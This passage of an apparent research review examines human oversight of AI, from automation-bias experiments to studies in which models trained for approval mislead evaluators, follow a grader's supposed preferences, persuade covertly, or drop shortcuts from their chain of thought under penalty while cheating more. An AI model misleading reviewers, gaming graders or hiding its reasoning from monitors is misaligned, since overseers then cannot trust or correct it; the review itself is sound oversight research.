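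The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Recruiters earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums, and bankers earned more if the applicants they chose had repaid more.

One group of professionals chose without AI help. A second group saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account. It favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. A third group saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

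Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. Despite the warning, they followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. So the improvement with the fair AI came from its design, and the professionals did not make an equivalent correction when they used the generic AI.

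The professionals often disagreed with the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. Judged by the number of overrides, oversight would have looked very active. But the professionals overrode the AI partly to favour applicants they already preferred, and its grades still pushed their remaining choices in a discriminatory direction.

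Incentives may explain some of this. The experiment paid people for performance, not for fairness. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time, and the generic one was more accurate, at about 91% against 85% in the researchers' checks. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which is a failure of fitting intentions more than of knowledge. Paying them for fair choices might have changed the result.

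*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports much higher compliance among other recruiters. The two percentages measure different things, but they make it hard to believe that people follow biased advice at any standard rate.

### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Whether adding a person helps depends on the comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis combined 106 experiments, nearly all on older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the meta-analysis's main results in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People using AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

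When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell which advice to take. This is a bad sign for oversight of very capable systems, because the gains came where the AI was weaker than the people.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports from the same meta-analysis that combining people with AI worsened decisions but improved content creation. In the studies from 2022–23, combining them had no overall effect, which left some hope that newer AI had solved the problem.

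The follow-up gives little support to that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, against 1,955 for the first, because few experiments measured the AI alone. It also slightly overstates the gap, because the higher of two measured averages tends to be the one raised by chance. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither figure can be used to predict what will happen in a particular workplace.

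Combinations of a person and an AI did better in experiments where each handled a different part of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis for further tests, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The result fits the theory, since a person who does a separate part of the job can add something without having to judge when the AI is wrong.

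People can also help an AI produce answers, rather than only approve finished ones. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Working with GPT-4o raised performance by 24 percentage points on average, and working with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 16. People with GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they cannot have just been copying its answers. But both models date from 2024, and the stronger the AI, the fewer questions a person can help with.

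Results for individuals are more encouraging than the averages. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* tested people on matching photographs of faces with help from a simulated recognition system. On average, the help made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the system alone. People who trusted the system gained more, although they also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes. Of the participants, 46.3% equalled or beat the system, but a person could equal it by accepting every answer, without catching any errors.

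The heart-sound study offers clearer examples of people catching errors. When the AI was right 60% or 50% of the time, participants scored higher than it did, so they must have corrected more of its answers than they made wrong. The second readers in breast screening, described earlier, also corrected many of an AI's mistaken opinions. But the experiments mostly show that people caught too few errors, or that they caught errors but also overrode correct answers.

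False overrides matter most when an aid is very good. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people using highly reliable aids perform better than they do alone but worse than the aid does alone, citing a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey and the 2024 meta-analysis. The pattern has appeared in baggage screening, medical diagnosis and face matching.

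In-Mind attributes this mainly to people's need to feel useful. They are responsible for the decision, and agreeing with the AI every time feels wrong even when it would give the best results. People also underestimate an AI after seeing its accuracy figures, and may reject a machine's advice when they would take the same advice from a colleague. These explanations would fit the first block of the heart-sound study, but that experiment did not test them, and poor sensitivity would be a simpler explanation.

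### Rare errors and long watches

People find it harder to catch an automated aid's errors when the aid is very reliable. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises an experiment on simulated command-and-control decisions that varied how reliable the automation was. The more reliable it was, the more people's accuracy fell when it failed. Accuracy fell further when the automation recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. When the automation worked, people were faster but no more accurate than they were without it.

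Reduced effort may be part of the cause. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to try as an AI becomes more accurate, so they can perform worse with a better AI than with a less accurate one. The previous section described a similar argument about pay.

Even a short run of good advice may make people less careful. In the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists described earlier, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the accuracy of moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong, only slightly above that of inexperienced readers.

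People also get worse at detecting problems over a long watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A similar decline appeared in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, described earlier, where the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell by roughly 70% over a long session. Those testers had to respond to every prompt. The decline may well be steeper for someone who only watches a screen, because they have even less to keep them alert.

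Most of the experiments in this section are too short or too busy to capture this. Forty heart sounds were apparently not enough to tire anyone, and many simulations include cues for when to pay attention. In a drone experiment described below, an alarm sounded whenever the drone was in trouble, so participants never had to notice the trouble themselves.

### Which remedies worked

Asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer is an obvious way to reduce deference, but the evidence on whether it works conflicts. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. In the heart-sound study, judging first had no overall benefit, and the group that did so had worse results in the last block. The worse results may not hold up, because they come from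 only 24 people per group with ten recordings each and contradict what the researchers had predicted. The lack of overall benefit is probably the more reliable finding.

A first judgement can help only if it is kept, and the heart-sound participants were free to change theirs. A hospital could instead record the first judgement and send every case where it differs from the AI's to a second physician. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, this would have sent every case with a correct first judgement for review. Schlicker and colleagues did not test this arrangement, which would take more staff time. They note that judging first might help physicians keep their skills, even if it does not immediately improve accuracy.

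Explanations look helpful on average. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from an AI that explained its output. But that average mixes right and wrong advice, and an explanation can add weight to either. Columbia DBMI reports especially strong deference, even among physicians, when they saw a language model's explanation before making up their own minds. (The next section deals with explanations that mislead.)

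The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows that an accurate explanation may do little to stop people from following a biased AI. The AI graded each characteristic separately, and the professionals could see the grades behind each recommendation on the screen. In one example, an applicant got two plus signs for being male and the rival got two minus signs for being female. Although the discrimination was clearly visible, the professionals' choices still moved in the AI's direction.

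There is less evidence that confidence scores help. In-Mind says people often struggle to use percentages, and suggests labels such as low, medium and high. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial for 50 physicians that began in January 2026, combines colour-coded confidence signals with information about the AI's usual accuracy, so a good result would not show which of the two had helped. A confidence signal in any format is useful only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

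The effect of training is hard to assess. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan whose participants had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The trial can measure how much bad advice harms trained physicians' diagnostic reasoning, but without an untrained group it cannot show how much the training protected them.

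A simple warning may help people supervise faulty AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 university students looked at coloured cells and decided whether imaginary patients had a disease. Some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some were told nothing about its accuracy. Warning students about errors reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias.

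That was an easy task for novices. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were also warned, but the warning helped them much less. This may be because a warning makes people more willing to reject an output without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Students counting coloured cells could check the evidence themselves, so extra suspicion helped them, but a recruiter choosing between two plausible applicants had much less to check.

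Feedback on results may also help. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they could not tell whether their decisions had turned out well. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, though the experiment did not test this. Raw outcomes are probably not enough, because the physicians who watched 60 patients recover or stay ill did not learn that the labels were useless. A table showing recovery rates with and without the drug for each label would have made this much easier to see.

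One remedy clearly raised accuracy by removing the person's choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions. For some participants, an AI blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Cutting six options to four or two did not significantly change accuracy. Only people with a single option did better, and they also decided faster and felt less responsible when the drone crashed.

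This worked because the AI always left the right action available in the first nine emergencies, the only ones that counted towards accuracy. In the tenth, every available action led to a crash. Participants could reject all the options, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions across the experiment. Faas and colleagues note that rejecting everything could not have saved the drone, so that choice was probably a pseudo-option. They question whether a human overseer should be required at all when a design improves safety only by leaving that person nothing to decide.

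### What laboratory tasks cannot show

The AI in these experiments errs far too often to represent a good system at work. The heart-sound AI was wrong in 20 of 40 cases, the mammogram system in 12 of its last 40, and the altered ChatGPT recommendations in three of six. Researchers use frequent errors because rare ones would require too many trials. If a system errs 2% of the time, a participant has to review about 500 outputs to see ten errors, and at 0.2% the number is 5,000. But if rare errors are harder to catch, these experiments may overestimate how well people would oversee a good system. Frequent errors can also make overseers look worse, because trusting an AI that is wrong half the time does far more damage than trusting one that is rarely wrong.

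The errors are also artificial. Schlicker and colleagues edited the AI's recommendations by hand, lowering its accuracy from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings. A real fault may come and go or affect only one group of patients, which would probably make it harder to notice. Researchers choose errors that someone can later identify as errors, which leaves out many disputed judgements.

Low stakes could bias the results either way. No patient suffers if a participant misjudges a recording, and a physician who fears harming someone may check the AI more carefully. But that physician may also defer to the AI more, for fear of having to justify ignoring it. Doctors in a clinic face interruptions and time pressure, but they also have more information. A doctor who can examine a breathless patient has a reason to doubt a "normal" result, which a participant who only hears a recording does not have.

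An experiment lasting an hour or so gives little evidence about habits that form over months. Regular users might learn where a tool tends to fail and check those cases closely. They might instead stop checking, or lose the skill to check, as later evidence from workplaces suggests. Short experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, and that probably depends on whether users ever find out about the errors they missed.

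AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that a gain in average performance may mask rare but severe failures. For example, a group of physicians could improve on a thousand routine scans and still do worse on the handful where a mistake is fatal. Few experiments include enough of those cases to detect such a decline.

Finally, these experiments tested one person at one screen, but a workplace can have other ways to notice a fault. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once. For example, a hospital could run the heart-sound AI on 20 recordings with known diagnoses every morning. The expected score would be about 18 correct answers at 90% reliability and about 12 at 60%, and a technician could notice that drop without listening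 to the recordings.

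## Experiments on AI that persuades or misleads the people judging it

In the heart-sound experiment, the AI gave its wrong advice as a label with no explanation. A language model usually gives reasons for a wrong answer, and those reasons can make a person worse at judging it. Training may have rewarded the model for answers that only look right, or the model may argue better than the person can. The model may also stop mentioning an error in the written reasoning that would have exposed it.

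### How rewarding approval can reward what only looks right

Approval training usually starts with people rating a sample of a model's answers. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because paying people to rate every answer would cost too much. The developer then adjusts the original model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This process never measures whether an answer is correct. It relies on the ratings instead, so the reward model learns to give high scores to answers with the kinds of errors that raters miss.

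Suppose a model can answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. Busy raters approve 80% of its correct answers, 30% of wrong answers in plain prose, and 70% of wrong answers that come with a confident argument and a quotation. On the 40 questions the model cannot answer, training can change little except how the wrong answers look. If training replaces all the plain wrong answers with confidently argued ones that include quotations, approval rises from 60% to 76% while accuracy stays at 60%. Raters then catch only 30% of the wrong answers, down from 70%, but a developer who tracks only approval would think the model had improved.

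In the earlier selection example, developers fixed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. Here, the number of errors stays the same, but obvious errors become subtle.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the standard form of approval training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has this effect when nobody is trying to build a misleading model. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

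In a programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program. Wen and colleagues got the correct answers from readers who had no time limit and, for the programming problems, from an average of 34 tests per problem.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once on ratings from a similar reading task and once on the general preferences of people who compare chatbots online. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, imitating the students, who had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot. The table compares evaluators' judgements of the models before and after training. The detection rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

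| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from a similar task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first reading condition, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

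Evaluators got worse even though they put in at least as much effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The decline affected most evaluators, including 90% of those judging programs. By the rough test given at the start, the machine defeated these people, because they had caught many more errors with the same effort before it was trained.

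The trained models' wrong answers had fewer of the signs of error that evaluators looked for. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of invented statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's more readable attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%.

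Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

The size of the effect that Wen and colleagues measured is now mainly of historical interest. The models were tiny by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. The experiment did not test whether people with more time or skill would have resisted better. But it shows that the effect can arise by accident, and the incentive behind it does not depend on model size.

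### Models that follow their grader

Wen and colleagues' models did not need to know anything about the people judging them, but some newer models reason explicitly about how their work will be scored. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) would probably check and adjusted their output to suit.

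A model that pursues what its developers want is hard to tell apart from one that pursues what its grader rewards, because both behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader and the developers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which did not include safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

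An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A developer who saw only the 9% would have thought the late version fairly honest, but its honesty depended on which grader the documents described.

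The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations on harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Later versions of o3 were more likely to follow the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little between versions. That counts against the simpler explanation that later versions absorbed the documents better.

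This experiment had no human judges, so its relevance to human oversight is an inference. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor of a deployed system as a grader, and a person who approves or rejects outputs does much the same job. If that person has three minutes per answer, a model can win approval without doing the work well. Nobody has shown that a model like the late o3 would exploit a human reviewer in this way. The versions tested were also not the ones OpenAI released.

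Replacing human raters with automated tests does not clearly solve the problem. The o3 versions came from a run that relied heavily on automated grading. Wen and colleagues also used an automatic reward for programming, but it covered only two easy tests, so training produced programs that fooled people. Training on true correctness worked better, but it requires a nearly complete check of the answer, and tasks with such a check need human review least.

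### Persuasion by argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, an online participant discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI or a person, without knowing which. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

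The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. The AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

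The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

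The participants' inability to spot false claims matters more for oversight than the contest with the debaters. Whether participants felt that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

These participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone argued with them. In ordinary use, an AI may seldom get the opportunity to argue with its user. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot to use as they liked. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally.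 Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21 points.

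The effect was small partly because 40% of people in the covert group never met the argument, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create openings. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even those who did receive the covert arguments moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is probably a weak argument, and the median covert conversation contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

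People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as the control group did. Participants in the open conversation could clearly see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and their views still shifted. So telling reviewers that a system may try to persuade them might not protect them much.

### Would a trained reviewer resist?

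Neither persuasion experiment tested people whose job is to check an AI's work. The reassuring result from Velez and colleagues applies poorly to them, because it depends partly on people rarely discussing the subject. A reviewer reads the AI's arguments for its own output all day, and in that respect is closer to the participants in the open conversation.

Persuasion fades, but this also gives reviewers little protection. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline matters a great deal for an election a year away, but a reviewer who is wrong only briefly can still approve a payment or discharge a patient by mistake.

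The best reason to expect reviewers to do better is that much of their work has a right answer, and they often have evidence about it. Participants discussing immigration or tax had no record that would settle the question. Knowledge also seems to help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is only indirect evidence of how far knowledge protects someone against the AI, because it compares the AI with human persuaders.

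Evidence is useful only if the reviewer has time to consult it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could consult the passage or run the program, but they still missed most of the trained reading model's errors and nearly half of the programming model's. If a reviewer took one minute to check each of the AI's 37 claims, checking would take more than twice as long as the conversation. The physicians described earlier had relevant expertise, but they still deferred more after reading a language model's explanation.

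Trained reviewers are therefore probably hardest to mislead when one quick check can settle the question. They are likely to be more vulnerable when the decision depends on judgement, because they can check every fact and still be persuaded of the wrong conclusion.

An organisation could limit how much a system may write in support of its own output. The slowed-down AI tied with the debaters, which suggests that such a limit would reduce the system's influence, but that study did not test reviewers. Even at human pace, the AI moved opinion by about ten points. A strict limit could also remove information that the reviewer needs.

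An auditor may be better placed than the reviewer to notice slanted advice. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so an auditor could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers.

Training a model for approval could also favour covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated a second, openly persuasive reply to each. A reward model that predicts users' preferences scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. This was a side analysis with a single reward model, so it is only weak evidence that training for approval would teach a model to persuade covertly.

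### When the written reasoning stops mentioning the shortcut

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read it, or have another AI do so, to see how the model reached its result. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that reading the chain of thought could catch far more cheating on coding tasks than watching only the model's actions and outputs, even when a weaker model did the reading.

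Developers want to penalise cheating wherever they see it, including in a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

During the run, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged progress by how often the model discussed cheating would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though it had grown.

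If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the written reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Even an overseer who noticed every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, but relied on nothing else, would have caught about 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

This is another form of the problem with approval training. The penalty applied to shortcuts that the grader could see in the text, so the model could avoid it either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. A comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning supports this explanation. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, according to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

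One small run and one comparison cannot show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. The model's reasoning in this run also still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts. Reading the reasoning would therefore remain worthwhile, provided nobody assumed the model had behaved well just because its reasoning mentioned no shortcut.

Reasoning can also be uninformative without any such penalty. The 2026 forum post *why do models task game* examines models that misreport how much of a task they have finished. Their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, and a typical line before a false report is "Let me summarize what I've done." The post leaves open whether the models intend to deceive or have a habit that happens to produce false reports. An overseer looking for a stated intention to mislead in such reasoning would find none, and would have to compare the report with the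 work.

### Can AI make the judge better?

AI critics can help people by pointing out possible flaws in another AI's answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

Some evidence from human judges supports debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what human judges believed before and after a debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). The judges were also more reliable when they were highly confident after the debate. An organisation might therefore act on confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

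The judges were still wrong 42% of the time after hearing both sides. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0, this is no real evidence of improvement.

In one study, weaker AI models acting as judges did not correct themselves through debate. This matters because researchers often use a weak model as a cheap stand-in for a human judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about weak judges, but it mainly tests debate as a way to produce training rewards, where the judge scores an answer accompanied by a critic's argument. The two results are compatible, since a judge might score answers better with a critic's help and still fail to revise a mistaken belief. Neither result shows that an AI judge is a safe substitute for testing people.

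Debate could partly solve the problem that Wen and colleagues found, because a critic could tell the rater that a quotation is invented before the rater rewards it. But debate may help least when the system is much stronger than its overseer, which is when people most need the help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges* cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate gave the overseer the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success rates in all four contests fell as the stronger system improved.

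The persuasion results are another reason for caution about debate, because the side with more claims may win if people respond to the number of claims and cannot tell true ones from false ones. Equal word limits would remove that advantage, but they would not help the judge tell who was right unless the honest side could point to something the judge can check. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, no second AI challenged the first, so the results do not show how well such a challenge would work.

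A critic may also help less when reviewers see the AI's answer first, as most workplace reviewers do. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies of ways to assist human judges and concludes that it is hard to help people who have already seen the answer of an AI they know is usually right. The debate experiment asked judges for their own belief first. That difference might explain why assistance helped more there, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

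Critics can also raise false alarms. Suppose a critic helps the earlier reviewer catch 80% of errors instead of 60%, but also leads the reviewer to wrongly reject 8% of correct outputs instead of 5%. Among 10,000 outputs of which 2% are wrong, the reviewer would catch 40 more errors but reject 294 more correct outputs. A study that reports only how many flaws a critic helped people find would leave out these additional wrong rejections.

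Most tests of AI assistance have used errors that nobody had optimised to get past a human judge, as Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Their own attempt at automatic detection shows why this matters. They used a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs that an output is bad. In earlier research, a similar probe had spotted faulty programs almost perfectly when the model had been deliberately trained to write them, scoring 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on programs that ordinary approval training had made misleading. A critic that does well on planted flaws could fail in the same way.

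## What records and fieldwork from deployed systems show

Deployed systems leave records of people overseeing AI for months, with real consequences, whereas most of the experiments described so far put people in front of an unfamiliar system for an hour or two. Approval software can log how often reviewers override the AI, how long each decision takes, how many cases are waiting and which documents a reviewer opened first. These logs are easy to collect, but judging whether the reviewers were right usually takes other evidence.

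### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 200, for an override rate of 2.0%. A second reviewer catches 60% of the errors (120) and wrongly rejects 1% of the correct outputs (98), for a rate of about 2.2%. The second reviewer lets 80 errors through, but a manager could hardly tell the two apart from their override rates. In a month with 1,000 outputs, they would override about 20 and 22 on average, and chance alone often moves such counts by four or five.

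In the notation used earlier, the override rate is pH + (1 − p)F, so the override rate alone is not enough to determine both the detection rate, H, and the false override rate, F.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time, or as its work becomes more complex, because this could mean they are giving in to it. Such a trend is ambiguous too, because overrides also become rarer when the AI improves. A decline within one shift is better evidence that people are giving in, since the software presumably doesn't change during the shift.

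An override rate can prove failure if someone has measured the error rate independently. If an audit finds that 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override only 1%, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors, even if every override is justified. No override rate can prove success in the same way. For that, someone has to re-examine the outputs that reviewers approved, which is slow when errors are rare. The second reviewer's 9,782 approvals contain 80 errors, so rechecking 500 of them would turn up only about four. (Planted errors, covered later, are a cheaper way to estimate the detection rate.)

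### What times, queues and clicks can establish

Time logs are most useful for showing that a reviewer could not have read everything they approved. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents were asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a 7,230-word log that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. At that speed, a reviewer who approved the answer after 90 seconds would have had time to read about 5% of the log.

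That would disprove any claim that the reviewer had examined how the agents reached their answer. The approval might still have been careful, because the reviewer might have checked the cities on a map. So a short review time is evidence of carelessness only if the organisation has said what the reviewer is supposed to check.

A long review time proves much less than a short one, since it may include time the reviewer spent on something else, such as a phone call. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking at patterns instead, such as review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, or that doesn't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. The second is probably more telling. Practice makes people faster, but someone who spends forty seconds each on a one-line change and a 600-line change is unlikely to have read both.

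Queue records allow a similar calculation even if nobody timed individual decisions. Four reviewers who each work seven hours a day have a total of 1,680 minutes, so if they clear 800 cases a day, they spend an average of at most 2.1 minutes on each. If the volume doubles and the same four people still empty the queue every day, they average at most about one minute per case, which would be a reason to look more closely at their reviews.

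Figures on review time from working systems are scarce and can be hard to interpret. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors who examined patients' bowels before, during and after a period of using AI that marks possible polyps. Less experienced doctors took a median of 10 minutes to inspect the bowel and experienced ones took 9, and both groups took longer while they had the AI. But the comparison leaves out many examinations in which the doctor took a biopsy or treated something, so it gives little idea of how long doctors spent on patients who had polyps.

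Logs of opened evidence can likewise show that a reviewer didn't check a scan, because they never opened it, but can't show that they looked at a scan they did open. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a classic method of making plant operators pay attention to a steady process by having them write down its readings, and notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Software that disables the "approve" button until the reviewer has opened every attachment would probably get reviewers to open more attachments without getting them to read much more.

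Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance. They also warn that a measure tends to become less useful once people are judged by it. For example, a reviewer who learns that approvals under a minute look bad can wait a minute before approving.

### What users of a coding agent approve

The most detailed approval figures come from the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. People who approve nearly every command are therefore still willing to reject a plan. A plan describes the intended result in ordinary language, and users know what result they want, whereas a command may be cryptic and the prompt interrupts their work.

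The 39% doesn't measure what share of bad plans users catch, though. Users may reject a good plan because they have thought of something to add, and nobody has published how many bad plans they accept.

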